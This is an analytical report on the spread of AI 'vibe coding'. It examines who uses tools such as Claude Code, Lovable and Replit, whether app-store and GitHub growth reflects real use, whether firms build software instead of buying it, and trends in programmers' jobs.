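Anthropic concludes that knowing the problem matters more than being able to code, while the Zurich experiment found that computer science knowledge helped even when students couldn't see any code. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's measure of expertise includes programming knowledge whenever the task calls for it. Its example of an expert session is of a user who knows the code base and its technical surroundings in depth. Anthropic also didn't measure whether people in other occupations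 could program, and many scientists and financial analysts can. The figures support the narrower claim that, among people who chose to use Claude Code, those with other jobs do nearly as well as those with software jobs.

The link between expertise and success may also be partly a product of the method, because both ratings come from the same transcript. If Claude misunderstands a request and has to ask about it, the user looks less expert and the session is more likely to fail, even if the misunderstanding was Claude's fault. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and broad type of occupation, but this doesn't remove the problem.

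Commits and automated tests are programmers' habits, so comparing occupations by the strict measure may miss successes by people who never use them. Even so, managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. Anthropic suggests that management skills may carry over to directing an agent, but also that managers may be more likely to tell Claude when they get what they want, which would inflate their rate. Software engineers may also attempt harder jobs. The five-point gap stayed the same for seven months, even as models got better and both groups improved.

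People with other jobs who use Claude Code are also unlikely to be typical of their professions. In a separate survey, linked to the usage records of about 9,700 regular Claude users, Anthropic found that 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. The Claude Code study didn't follow users after their sessions, so it can't show whether anyone went on to use the code.

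### A teacher's application for school trips

A session can succeed by Anthropic's standard long before the software is ready. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes an application for managing school trips, built by a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no programming experience. The teacher wrote most of a long description of the application in Romanian, including details such as class sizes, payments and which students could join which trip. The teacher's co-author, a computer scientist, added four technical requirements, such as enforcing the links between tables.

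Google's tool produced a working application in about seven minutes, with menus in good Romanian and sample data about real schools and towns. The two then spent more than 24 working hours testing it. The list of students who owed money included everyone enrolled in a trip, whether or not they had paid. It also left out dates of birth, which were needed under the description to tell apart two students with the same name. Users could not sort the list of students or copy a name from it. The computer scientist built a Microsoft Access version from the same description in about four hours.

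Mancas and Mancas conclude that almost anybody can vibe code, but the teacher they describe was already a skilled user of Access applications, had recently completed a Google course on AI, and had a computer scientist to check the database. The case is better evidence for Anthropic's point about expertise, since finding the fault in the payments list required knowing what a school needs from such a list.

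### What people without programming experience make

*From Prompting to Verification* surveyed people whom records of coding agents tend to miss. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed answers from 54 people without programming training, 54 novices and 54 professionals, all of whom had vibe coded.

| Share who reported | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
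|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe coding for a job or freelance work | 28% | 32% | 69% |
| Vibe coding as a hobby or creative pursuit | 65% | 54% | 35% |
| Making small scripts or automations | 52% | 65% | 70% |
| Making web or mobile applications | 32% | 32% | 37% |
| Making production software for work | 17% | 15% | 33% |
| Using ChatGPT | 78% | 69% | 80% |
| Using Claude | 6% | 15% | 28% |

The non-developers mostly built things for themselves, and few used a specialised coding tool. They agreed more strongly than professionals that AI let them build software they could not have built otherwise. Each group had 54 people, so most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, but the differences in job and hobby use are too large for that.

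Non-developers and professionals differed more in how they dealt with errors. Non-developers were more likely to ask the AI to try again instead of finding the fault themselves, and more likely to give up because they couldn't understand the code. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it. The only people who said they never checked it were non-developers.

People who did more coding by hand checked AI's code more often and asked it to try again less often. The amount they coded by hand predicted these habits better than the group they belonged to. The labels "non-developer" and "professional" added no significant information once the researchers controlled for hand coding and for how long and how heavily people had vibe coded. This resembles Anthropic's finding on job titles, though a sample of 162 could easily miss a modest effect.

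Participants' labels for their own programming experience were unreliable. The researchers asked 96 of them about it twice, about four weeks apart, and 25 changed their answer, mostly towards "novice". Most of those 25 had probably never been sure which label fitted, though some may have learned something from a month of vibe coding. Company reports on how many of their users are "non-technical" rely on the same kind of self-description.

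### The customers of prompt-to-app builders

Lovable has published more about its customers than most of its competitors have. Its *A first look at the build economy* (2026) draws on usage data from January 2025 to May 2026 and a survey of users. It reports that 80% of the people building on the service have "self-identified non-technical roles", that nearly two-thirds work outside the technology industry, and that founders, designers and salespeople are the fastest-growing groups.

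Business Insider's *5 Surprising Things We Just Learned About the People Who Use Lovable* (2026) reports more results from the survey of over 14,300 users. About 80% build alone, down from 88.8% earlier in the year. Over 37% of those from non-technical backgrounds have more than ten years' experience in their field, so many know their problem well, as successful users in Anthropic's study did. Lovable's users vary more in occupation than in gender, with men making up 82.1% and women 14%.

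People in non-technical roles may still have technical skills. A founder may have been a programmer, and a designer may have been making websites for years. The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* adds that nobody has audited the data and that surveys of active users attract enthusiasts. People who tried Lovable briefly and gave up probably didn't answer the survey.

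Evidence from other companies suggests that the mix of users depends on the product. In *Marketing executive at Bolt.new on AI code editor adoption patterns*, an interview by the private-company research firm Sacra, the executive recalls expecting marketers and technical writers to use Bolt, a competitor of Lovable, but much of the early demand came from experienced programmers who wanted to build the visible parts of websites faster. Retool's *2025 builder report* (2025) found that most of the people it surveyed were not software engineers, but Retool sells tools for building internal company software, so its users include many operations managers.

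### Users, paying users and surviving applications

Lovable was nearing 8 million total users in November 2025, according to Çıtak (2025) in *Lovable surges toward 8 million users after $200 million funding round*. Replit had 50 million in March 2026, according to Bowden (2026) in *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation*. However, Replit started in 2016, and for nearly eight years it was mainly a website where students, hobbyists and professionals wrote code in a browser. Its total includes people who used it before AI could write their code, so it doesn't show how many people build software with AI. The same is true of the "hundreds of millions of projects" that Abdulhussein (2026) mentions in *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1*.

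Counts of paying customers are scarcer. Sramana Mitra's *Replit's Next Billion-Dollar Opportunity* (2026), a post promoting a programme for entrepreneurs, reports that Replit has 500,000 business customers. Sacra's *Lovable at $17M ARR* reports that Lovable had 30,000 paying customers in February 2025, when its annualised revenue (current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $17 million, or roughly $570 per customer. In November 2026 Verna, who runs growth at Lovable, put its annualised revenue at over $600 million in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (2026). If customers still paid $570 a year on average, Lovable would have just over a million of them. The true number could be well below that, because Lovable now sells to large companies, which pay much more.

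Lovable's revenue has grown much faster than the number of projects its users start. New projects rose sevenfold, from about 25,000 a day in February 2025 to 1.2 million a week (about 171,000 a day) in November 2026, while revenue rose about 35-fold. Lovable therefore earns about five times as much per new project as it did, probably because it has more corporate customers and because committed users buy more. Its revenue growth is a poor measure of how many new people have started to build.

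Lovable and Replit both claim that their customers stay, but the measure they use, net dollar retention, can exceed 100% even when most customers leave. It compares what one group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier. If ten people each pay $25 a month, and a year later seven have left and the other three pay $100 each, the total has risen from $250 to $300. Net dollar retention is then 120%, although 70% of the customers have gone. Sacra reports that Lovable claimed a figure above 100% in November 2025. Replit's chief executive claims a very low cancellation rate and net dollar retention "as high as" 300%, which presumably describes its best customers.

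None of these announcements gives the share of applications still running after some months, but visits offer a rough substitute. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026), published in August, reported more than 60 million projects since the company's launch and over 900 million visits a month, or about 15 a month per project. Web traffic is usually very uneven. If the most popular 1% of projects received 90% of the visits, the rest would average one and a half a month, which is what a project gets when its maker opens it occasionally. A low count needn't mean failure, since a tool for requesting leave, used by twenty people who each make six requests a year, might get only about ten visits a month.

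The same announcement lists "abandoned app clean-up" among the new features for businesses. Lovable probably built it because corporate customers had accumulated applications that nobody used.

Income is a stricter test, though it applies only to people who want to sell something. In Lovable's survey, 54.6% said they were building a business, and another 24.6% had a side project they hoped to earn money from. Business Insider reports that 60.5% had not yet earned anything from their projects, while Lovable said in August that more than a third of those who hoped to earn money were doing so. These figures are consistent if the 60.5% covers only people who hoped to earn money, in which case about 31% of all respondents had earned something. That includes people who earned any amount, and Lovable hasn't said how many earn enough to live on. These are early results, since Lovable introduced its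 own payment feature only in February 2026.

### What share of the population builds

Moore (2026), in *Most People Can't Vibe Code. Here's How We Fix That*, argues that vibe coding has not reached ordinary people. Moore, who works for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wrote in February that the users were largely developers, founders, designers and product managers, "maybe 1% of the population", but gave no source for the 1%.

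Moore explains that many of the best tools need a terminal, access keys for other services, or a separate computer to run on, and that people who have never made software struggle to publish what they build and won't notice its security flaws. Moore also thinks a lack of imagination is an underrated obstacle, because people who don't know what software can do have trouble thinking of anything to ask for. Moore has no engineering background and reports finishing about half of the projects started, copying many error messages into the AI tool along the way.

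As an investor, a16z has reasons to describe the market this way. Its essay presents the gap as an opportunity and invites founders working on it to get in touch. But the firm also has a stake in Replit, which tells customers that anyone can already build software, so the argument doesn't simply serve a16z's interests.

Lovable's 80% and Moore's 1% are compatible, partly because they divide people differently. Lovable counts founders and designers as non-technical, while Moore puts them in the small group that already knows its way around technology. The companies' user totals are also consistent with Moore's figure. Lovable's 8 million users and Replit's 50 million add up to about 0.7% of the world's population, even including idle accounts and counting people who use both twice.

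These totals leave out people who ask a general chatbot for a script or a small web page, as most of the non-developers on Prolific did. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) gives an upper limit for this group in the United States. In a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, about half said they had used a chatbot, up from a third in 2024. About four in ten used one to search for information, and 38% of employed adults used one for tasks at work, which would include an office worker's script. Pew does not list making software among the common uses.

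If one in ten of those chatbot users had ever asked for a working program, that would be 5% of American adults, five times Moore's figure. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, and it is hard to measure. In the Prolific study, 386 of the 665 people who answered the screening questions had vibe coded, but the researchers were looking for particular groups among people who take online studies for money. All About Cookies' *Vibe Coding Statistics*, sponsored by the app-builder company Base44, reports a survey of 1,000 US adults on why they don't turn their ideas into apps, and says that the obstacle isn't money or time.

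A better survey would also ask whether anybody had used the program in the past month. That would distinguish someone who once generated a birthday quiz from someone who built the tool their whole office uses to book leave.

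## How many new apps appear, and how many people use them

App stores hold some of the information such a survey would collect, since they record when each app first appears and give some indication of how many people install it. Demirer and colleagues used these records to check whether the gains they had measured among individual programmers led to more software for the public. They covered Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store (which offers small add-ons, or "extensions", for Google's web browser) and SourceForge (an older site for desktop programs).

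Stores often remove apps, so counting the apps in today's catalogue by launch date would undercount earlier years and show growth that never happened. For the two phone stores, Demirer and colleagues licensed weekly copies of the whole catalogue since 2020 and dated each app from the first copy that listed it. They left out apps by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which often come with the phone.

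| Store | Earlier new apps per month | Latest new apps per month |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 (April 2026) |
| Google Play | about 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 (mid-2026) |
| Chrome extensions | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 (mid-2026) |

SourceForge showed no acceleration, which is consistent with its developers using AI less. Growth in Chrome extensions picked up in 2024, before coding agents, perhaps because extensions are simple enough for autocomplete to make a difference. Google Play had more than 120,000 new apps a month in mid-2020, and the recent rise has made up less than a quarter of the drop that followed. Google also removes far more apps than the other stores, which makes its counts noisier.

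Apple's count of new apps at least doubled, while the established developers in the same study published only about 20% more releases after adopting supervised agents. The two measures differ, because a release can be a new version of an old program. But unless app makers gained far more than other developers, much of the increase in new apps probably came from people who had published little or nothing before.

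### Newer counts

Sensor Tower and Appfigures, two firms that estimate app-store activity, have each published totals for Apple's store. Sensor Tower's totals are reported in *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted by The Star, and in The Information. Appfigures published its totals in *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025), almost four weeks before the year ended.

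| Year | Sensor Tower | Appfigures |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 890,000 (peak) | |
| 2022 | 420,000 (low) | 434,000 |
| 2023 | | 424,000 (low) |
| 2024 | about 460,000 (implied by its growth rates) | 448,000 |
| 2025 | about 600,000 | 557,000 |
| First half of 2026 | about 560,000 | |

If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will exceed the 2016 peak by about a quarter. Sensor Tower counted 235,800 new apps in the first quarter, up 84% on a year earlier. That leaves about 324,000 of the first-half total for the second quarter, or 108,000 a month. The monthly figure is close to Demirer and colleagues' figure for April, although they got their data from a different supplier.

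The number of new apps grew 80% in the first quarter on Apple's store and 60% across the Apple and Google stores together, according to Appfigures data reported in TechEDT's *App store growth surges*. If the two stores had been adding about the same number of new apps beforehand, Google Play's growth in new apps was about 40%. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* recommends taking reports from such trackers with "a large grain of salt", but finds this one believable because the surge began around the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

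### How Apple and Google handled the inflow

Apple rejects many of the new apps submitted to its store. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company rejected over 2 million submissions in 2025. MacTech (2026), quoting Apple, gives a total of 9.1 million submissions, including updates, and says that 1.2 million of the rejections were of new apps. That is about two rejections for each new app that entered the store, though the same app can be rejected more than once. Apple also gained 306,000 new developers that year.

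The 2025 total works out to about 175,000 submissions a week. In the spring of 2026, according to Apfelpatient, a news site about Apple, the company was processing over 200,000 a week, and by October the average was 378,000.

In Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026), small game studios describe waits of up to several weeks for approval and rejections that seemed automated and mistaken. Apple says reviews take 1.5 days on average, the same figure it gave in the spring. Both accounts can be true because Apple has prioritized updates to existing apps, so new apps can wait much longer than average. Apple also told the New York Times in July that it reviewed 90% of submissions within 48 hours. If that still held in October, nearly 38,000 submissions a week would have taken longer than that.

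Apple has also automated more of the review process and made it harder to resubmit an app without fixing its faults. In June it tightened its rules on low-quality apps. According to the new wording quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple may remove apps in overcrowded categories "if they are not updated, improved, or do not attract customers", and may expel developers who keep submitting low-effort ones. MacRumors' *App Store Review Guidelines* lists a separate report that Apple had blocked updates to popular vibe-coding apps, which people use to make software.

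The studios say Google's review times have stayed about the same. Google Play had a smaller inflow of apps and more practice at removing them.

Apple takes 30% of what customers spend inside apps, or 15% from smaller developers, so it gains from new apps that sell something. But the analyst Eric Seufert told the New York Times that vibe-coded apps may carry advertisements instead, which earn Apple nothing.

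### Packages, projects and posts

Software that programmers make for one another has grown quickly too. Malo and colleagues counted new packages (bundles of ready-made code) on the public sites that distribute them for various programming languages. On the Python site, PyPI, the number of new packages grew 26% a year before ChatGPT, 1% a year from December 2022 to January 2025, and 23% a year after that. On the site for the language Rust, growth went from 39% to 19% to 123% over the same periods. The acceleration remained when they screened out likely throwaways, for instance by counting a Python package only if it had a second release within 90 days.

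Activity on GitHub also jumped. In the first quarter of 2026, developers uploaded code to public projects 80% more often than a year earlier, compared with 15% growth in a typical earlier year. The number of developer accounts rose by 13.7 million that quarter, compared with an average of 5.9 million in 2023 and 2024. People created 67% more public projects over the latest twelve months than over the twelve before. In a separate analysis, Demirer and colleagues found that total GitHub activity grew almost linearly from 2019 to 2024, then began growing faster in early 2025. Merged pull requests rose more sharply than new projects, as their model of bottlenecks would predict.

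Programmers and others use "Show HN" posts to present things they have made on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These posts averaged 3,846 a month over the latest year, up from 823 in early 2022, and their share of all posts rose from 3.3% to 12.9%.

Malo and colleagues warn that this timing does not prove that coding agents caused the growth. They tested how closely the package counts follow the arrival of agents by moving the assumed turning point month by month from August 2024 to August 2025. Growth accelerated whichever month they chose, but the best-fitting month was August 2024 for Python, half a year before the first preview of Claude Code, and August 2025 for Rust. These were the first and last months they tried, so an earlier date might fit Python better and a later one might fit Rust better. They suggest that changes in the sites' policies, spam, or a different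 mix of developers could also have raised the counts. Many new GitHub accounts and projects are unused.

Another of their measures links the growth to AI more directly. In September 2026, 16.5 million public commits credited an AI tool, almost twenty times as many as a year earlier. This is evidence that people use agents for a lot of public code, though part of the increase may come from tools that add the credit line automatically.

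### Whether anyone uses the new apps

Demirer and colleagues measured use by adding up the audience that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months. Google publishes installation counts as ranges, such as 1,000 to 5,000. Chrome's store publishes the number of current users, and the researchers used the highest number each extension reached. Apple publishes neither, so they counted customer ratings.

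Total early use did not rise in any of the stores. The number of ratings for new iPhone apps and downloads of new Android apps was about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and use of new Chrome extensions kept falling, as it had before agents arrived. A larger share of new apps also had almost no users. Between January 2025 and the end of the data, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten users rose from 18% to 31%. On Google Play, the share with 100 downloads or fewer rose less.

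Sensor Tower's newer figures also show little extra demand. Customers downloaded apps from Apple's store 35.4 billion times in 2025, up 3%, and 17.6 billion times in the first half of 2026, up 2%, while the number of new apps doubled. The download totals include old apps as well as new ones.

Marco Pérez, a Chicago software engineer interviewed by the New York Times, had never made a mobile app before he released two that did better than most. The first, for reading news, took seven weeks to build and prepare with AI tools. It has had 1,300 downloads and made a profit of about $500. The second, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week. It has had 20,000 downloads and made about $3,000.

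### How much consumers gained

From these results, Demirer and colleagues infer that consumers have gained little from the additional apps. Total use would have risen if agents had produced new hits, or if thousands of specialised apps had each found a few users, which economists call the "long tail". The remaining possibility is that people replaced an app they already had with a new one that suited them better. The researchers argue that these better apps would then have collected at least ten ratings, yet a growing share of new apps did not.

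This last step is weaker than it looks, because a smaller share of a larger total can still be a larger number. If the share of apps with at least ten ratings drops from 21% to 14%, the number of such apps still rises if the total grows by more than half. Sensor Tower's count for early 2026 was 84% higher than a year earlier, which would mean about 23% more apps with at least ten ratings. On those figures, about 6 in every 100 additional apps reached ten ratings, compared with 21 in every 100 apps before. If the share had already fallen to 14% in late 2025, when fewer apps were coming out, the number reaching ten ratings may not have risen at all.

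Ten ratings may also be a high threshold. If one user in a hundred leaves a rating, an app needs about a thousand users to reach it, and Pérez's first app would only just qualify.

Small gains could also be hard to see in the totals. Suppose a month's new apps receive a million ratings, mostly for a few hits, and agents then add 40,000 apps with two ratings each. The total rises by 8%, but one fewer hit that month could cancel the increase.

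However, the flat totals are stronger evidence against the idea that choice improved than Demirer and colleagues suggest. They note that people have limited time for apps, so better choices need not increase overall use. But their totals include only new apps, and these would have risen if many people had switched from older ones, even with overall use unchanged. The totals could still have stayed flat despite better choice if new apps mostly compete with one another, so that ten new habit trackers share the users that three would have had. A large gain to consumers by early 2026 therefore looks unlikely, but a small one could easily have gone undetected.

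The usage figures also don't explain why the new apps have so few users. One possible explanation is low quality. Now that code takes less effort to write, people publish projects they would once have judged not worth the work, and agents help less with testing, polishing and finding out what customers want than with writing code. The other is slow discovery. People find apps through search results, recommendations and friends, which don't expand when the number of apps doubles. Similarly, the Hacker News front page doesn't grow when nearly five times as many people post their projects.

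Following the same apps for longer would help to show whether they have few users because they are poor or because few people have noticed them. Good apps that few people have noticed should keep gaining users in their second year, while poor ones should stop growing or disappear. Demirer and colleagues got similar results when they used periods other than three months, which is slight evidence against slow discovery, but even the first apps built with agents were little more than a year old when their data ended. They also have no usage data for the biggest wave of new apps, which began in the spring of 2026.

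### New books on Amazon

Amazon's bookshop has expanded in a similar way. Demirer and colleagues report that Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. Readers did, however, get some benefit from the long tail of less popular books.

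The average number of users per app can fall even as more people find an app they use. Suppose a shop has 100 new books with ten readers each, then adds 200 more with one reader each. The average drops from ten readers to four, but 200 more people have found something to read. The shop would have to keep the additional books from hiding the good ones. Another study that Demirer and colleagues cite found that AI-era supply pushed some established sellers out of a marketplace for stock images.

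Apps may differ from books because of how people use them. Someone who finishes a novel wants another one, but someone whose habit tracker works has little reason to try a second. Books also don't need updates when a phone's operating system changes, or require buyers to trust them with personal data. Timing could matter too, since language models could draft a passable book at least two years before agents could build most of an app. If timing is the main difference, use of new apps should start to catch up as the first agent-built ones get older.

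### Software that never enters a store

All of these counts leave out private software such as the manager's leave tool. If the office published it in Apple's store, its twenty users might leave only two ratings, putting it among the 86% with fewer than ten ratings. A Chrome extension that all eight members of a team use every day also falls below the threshold of ten users. Apple's new rule on apps that don't attract customers gives people another reason to keep such tools out of its store.

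App store counts could leave out a lot of software. Lovable's customers start about 1.2 million projects a week, roughly fifty times the number of new apps that reach Apple's store. Most of those projects may be experiments, and some are public websites, but if a tenth were useful private tools, the store counts would barely change.

Ratings and downloads also measure audience size, not how much the software is worth to each person. A game that 10,000 people open once scores far higher than a script that saves one accountant a hundred hours a year. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may not track value, especially for free apps. Their inference about consumers covers only software that people publish for strangers.

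Private tools seem to be common among people who program. Malo and colleagues cite Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of developers, in which 77% of the 13,338 respondents who said they built software in-house made small scripts and 63% made internal tools for their team. The survey provides little evidence about managers, teachers or accountants who build with AI, because the respondents chose to take part in a survey for developers. It also did not measure how much time the tools saved.

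## Whether firms build instead of buying, and what happens to programmers' jobs

An office that builds its own tool for tracking staff leave may no longer need to pay for one. App stores have no record of such a tool, but skipping the purchase should eventually affect what firms spend. About a third of people surveyed say their firms have skipped at least one software purchase, yet purchased software makes up a growing share of what US firms invest in software.

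### What firms say they have stopped buying

The consultancy McKinsey asked most directly whether firms build software instead of buying it. In its report *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase, of a whole product or a single feature, because coding agents let it make its own version. The report is based on a May and June survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, weighted by each country's share of world output.

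A firm can answer "yes" after skipping a single feature, and a company with 30,000 employees considers so many purchases that it could easily skip one. It might not have made that purchase anyway. Only about two in ten organisations were using coding agents at scale, so roughly a third or more of the skipped purchases must come from organisations still at an earlier stage.

In McKinsey's survey, 6% of respondents credited AI with a significant effect and at least 5% of operating profit. Nearly half of this group reported skipping a software purchase, compared with 31% of other respondents. The group was also about three times as likely as the others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents. EY (2026) polled at least 500 senior US executives for a July report and likewise found that many firms were developing custom software in-house. Most leaders were reconsidering their approach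 because of the cost of running AI.

In Stack Overflow's developer survey (2026), only 18.6% of developers who built software in-house were replacing a paid vendor, according to Malo and colleagues.

This figure can be consistent with McKinsey's because it is based on people, while McKinsey's is based on organisations. Suppose a firm has twenty developers who all write scripts for internal use, and two of them build a replacement for a paid product. The firm would answer "yes" to McKinsey, but only 10% of its developers would report replacing a vendor. A firm can also build a tool instead of buying one when it has no existing vendor to replace.

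Retool's *The build vs. buy shift* (2026) reports that 35% of teams had already replaced some function of at least one paid online product. That is close to McKinsey's figure, but Retool's *Build vs buy* (2026) describes the sample as 817 of its own customers and builders. They had already chosen a product for making internal tools, so they probably build more of their own software than most teams do.

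None of these surveys measures how much money firms saved, or whether they kept using what they built. Malo and colleagues describe how the software company Lucid compared commercial tools for researching customer accounts, then built its own, Archie, to work with Lucid's data. Lucid mentions the costs of running the tool, code review and security work, and uncertainty about who would maintain it.

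### What the national accounts record

The US national accounts divide firms' software investment into three types. *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Redmond, 2026) defines packaged software as bought off the shelf, custom software as adapted by another business to the customer's needs, and own-account software as developed by the firm itself. Malo and colleagues give the shares for packaged and own-account software, and custom software makes up the rest.

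| Share of US software investment | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Custom, bought from another business | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| In-house | 14.0% | 13.3% |

The fall in the in-house share is weak evidence that firms are building less, because statisticians value in-house software by what it costs to make. They estimate what firms pay developers for time spent on it and add an allowance for other costs. Suppose a firm has ten developers who each earn $150,000 and spend half their time on new internal tools. Their pay for that time adds $750,000 to in-house investment. If coding agents let them build three times as many tools, the figure is still $750,000. If the firm then lays off five developers, the figure falls to $375,000, even though the remaining five build 50% more tools than all ten did without the agents.

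If an office manager uses an agent to build a tool for tracking staff leave, the tool adds nothing to software investment in the national accounts, because the manager is not paid as a developer. Brookings' *Counting AI* reports that the accounts also record most spending on prompt libraries and internal AI evaluation systems as an operating cost instead of an investment.

The accounts do record purchases, though, so the rise in the packaged share is better evidence that firms have not turned away from vendors on a large scale. It doesn't rule out many small decisions to build. *Private fixed investment* (2025), from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts total software investment in 2024 at $693 billion, about half of it for packaged software. If 32% of firms, with 32% of the spending, each cut their packaged software purchases by 1%, the total would fall by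 about $1.1 billion, or 0.16% of software investment. The packaged share rose by 3.3 percentage points in three years, which would easily hide such a small drop.

The fall in the in-house share may also be recent. FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025) gives in-house investment of $84.3 billion in 2022, $93.0 billion in 2023 and $97.4 billion in 2024. Dividing by the totals gives shares of 14.0%, 14.4% and 14.1%, so the share had barely changed by 2024 on those figures. The government has since revised them. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the update that began on 30 September covered 2021 to early 2026, so part of the apparent fall could come from the revisions.

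Custom software lost more of its share than in-house software did. This could mean that firms now build for themselves what they used to hire contractors to build, or that contractors charge less because they use AI too. It could equally mean that packaged software, including AI products, grew faster.

Investors have been more worried than these figures seem to justify. Klotz reports that an index of US software companies' shares fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026, amid predictions that customers would build their own replacements. Share prices reflect what investors expect over many years, so they can fall long before any loss of sales, and those expectations can be wrong.

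Installations of paid products have also kept growing. Malo and colleagues used records from Homebrew, a program many developers use to install software on Apple computers. Yearly installs of Notion, a note-taking product, rose from 6,140 in 2019 to 60,782 in 2026, and the open-source alternative AppFlowy had 2.4% as many. Installs of Postman, a tool for testing connections between programs, more than doubled over the same period, but Bruno, a free alternative, went from almost none to 54% of Postman's total. Bruno predates ChatGPT, so it isn't a clear example of what coding agents can do.

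### Free alternatives to paid products

Firms that stop buying a product can start from a free published alternative instead of writing a replacement from scratch, and agents make such alternatives quicker to produce. Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products, including Photoshop, Notion and Grammarly, before looking for alternatives, so that they wouldn't pick only products with famous imitators.

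The number of alternatives Malo and colleagues found depends heavily on how they counted. They found 45 when a project had to name the product it competed with and have at least 50 GitHub "stars" (users' bookmarks). They found 575 when a project only had to seem to do the product's main job and have at least 20 stars. They treat 575 as an upper limit because the broader search relied partly on keywords.

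A third of the 575 projects appeared after February 2025, when Anthropic released the first preview of Claude Code. Of these newer projects, 47% contained instruction files for coding agents, compared with 11% of the older ones. Simple products attracted new competitors fastest. All six alternatives to the screen recorder Screen Studio appeared after February 2025, as did four of the five alternatives to Smallpdf. The paraphrasing tool QuillBot got no new alternatives, perhaps because people can ask a chatbot to paraphrase.

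Projects calling themselves an "open source alternative" also rose from 3.3 to 11.9 per 100,000 new GitHub projects between 2022 and the latest twelve months, so their growth isn't only a result of GitHub's growth. Under the strict rule, newer alternatives had a median of four contributors, against 167 for those that existed before ChatGPT. Older projects have had longer to recruit, but a firm that relies on a four-person project still runs a bigger risk that nobody will maintain it.

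The Craft suite is the most extreme case so far. Between 30 September and 7 October 2026, its makers created 12 applications aimed at products including Photoshop, Premiere Pro, Excel and AutoCAD. According to Malo and colleagues, the suite reached 2.6 million lines of code and 11,760 commits in 12 days of public development. At least 61% of the commits credited an AI tool. More than 2,000 outsiders reported problems or made requests, and 876 proposed changes to the code.

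Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude* reported that the creator planned to match Adobe's products fully within a month. The makers' own plans, which Malo and colleagues examined on 12 October, were more cautious. The makers labelled nine applications as alpha versions and three as even earlier, and rated them a median of 50% ready for real work. Ratings ranged from 38% for the AutoCAD alternative to 62% for the Illustrator alternative.

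Popular AI's *ArtCraft review* (2026) tested the suite and concluded that it could not yet replace Adobe's products for most professionals. PhotoCraft, the Photoshop alternative, managed basic and moderate image editing but did not handle Photoshop files reliably. Its makers at first emphasised how many of Photoshop's features it included, but lowered their estimate after people began using it, because a feature could be present and still behave differently from the original.

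ArtCraft's *Capable open source tools* now lists seventeen applications, with labels such as "early alpha" and "in development". The makers have added five products while earlier ones were unfinished, which fits the pattern of code growing much faster than finished software. But a product that its makers call 45% ready may already be good enough for a customer who only crops pictures.

### Programmers' jobs through earlier waves of tools

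Programmers might just change employers if customers build more software and vendors sell less, but there might be fewer programming jobs overall if agents do the building. Earlier tools that made programming faster did not reduce the number of jobs over the long run. Hardly anyone was paid to program in 1950, but by 2000 more than a million Americans were, after four decades of COBOL, fourth-generation languages, spreadsheets and Visual Basic.

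The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers about how many people work in each occupation. It counts "computer programmers", who mainly turn other people's designs into code, separately from "software developers", who also design the software. The rounded figures are only roughly comparable over time because the definitions have changed.

| Year | Computer programmers | Software developers | Both |
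|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 530,000 | 640,000 | 1.17 million |
| 2010 | 330,000 | 880,000 | 1.21 million |
| 2023 | 120,000 | 1.66 million | 1.78 million |

The number of computer programmers fell by more than three-quarters while the total rose by half. Some of this is relabelling, because employers came to prefer the grander title, and some firms moved routine coding abroad. The change also fits Brooks's distinction between deciding what software should be and expressing it in code, since jobs that combined the two became common as jobs that were mostly coding became rare.

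The combined total barely grew between 2000 and 2010, a decade that began with the collapse of the dot-com boom. It then grew about 3% a year until 2023, in line with Bessen's estimate from output and productivity. So a long pause in hiring can follow a boom without any new technology causing it. These figures don't show that better tools caused the growth, because computers, phones and internet connections got cheaper at the same time and gave people more reasons to want software.

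### Hiring since 2022

Malo and colleagues use an index from the jobs website Indeed that sets US software development postings in February 2020 at 100. The January 2025 value is calculated from the 16% rise they report since then.

| Date | Software job postings |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | 233.9 |
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | 142.5 |
| January 2025 | about 67.5 |
| Early October 2026 | 78.3 |

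Measured in index points, most of the fall in software job postings came before ChatGPT, with 91 of the 156 points between the peak and the latest value lost by then. In percentage terms, postings fell 39% before ChatGPT and another 53% from then to January 2025. They have risen since, during the period when coding agents spread. Postings for all jobs are about 4% above their February 2020 level, while software postings are 22% below theirs.

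Employment has changed much less. Software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, 1.7% below their peak of 664,300 in November 2022. This count includes sales and support staff and leaves out the many programmers who work for banks, retailers and consultancies. If firms were moving development in-house, publishers would lose programmers to their customers.

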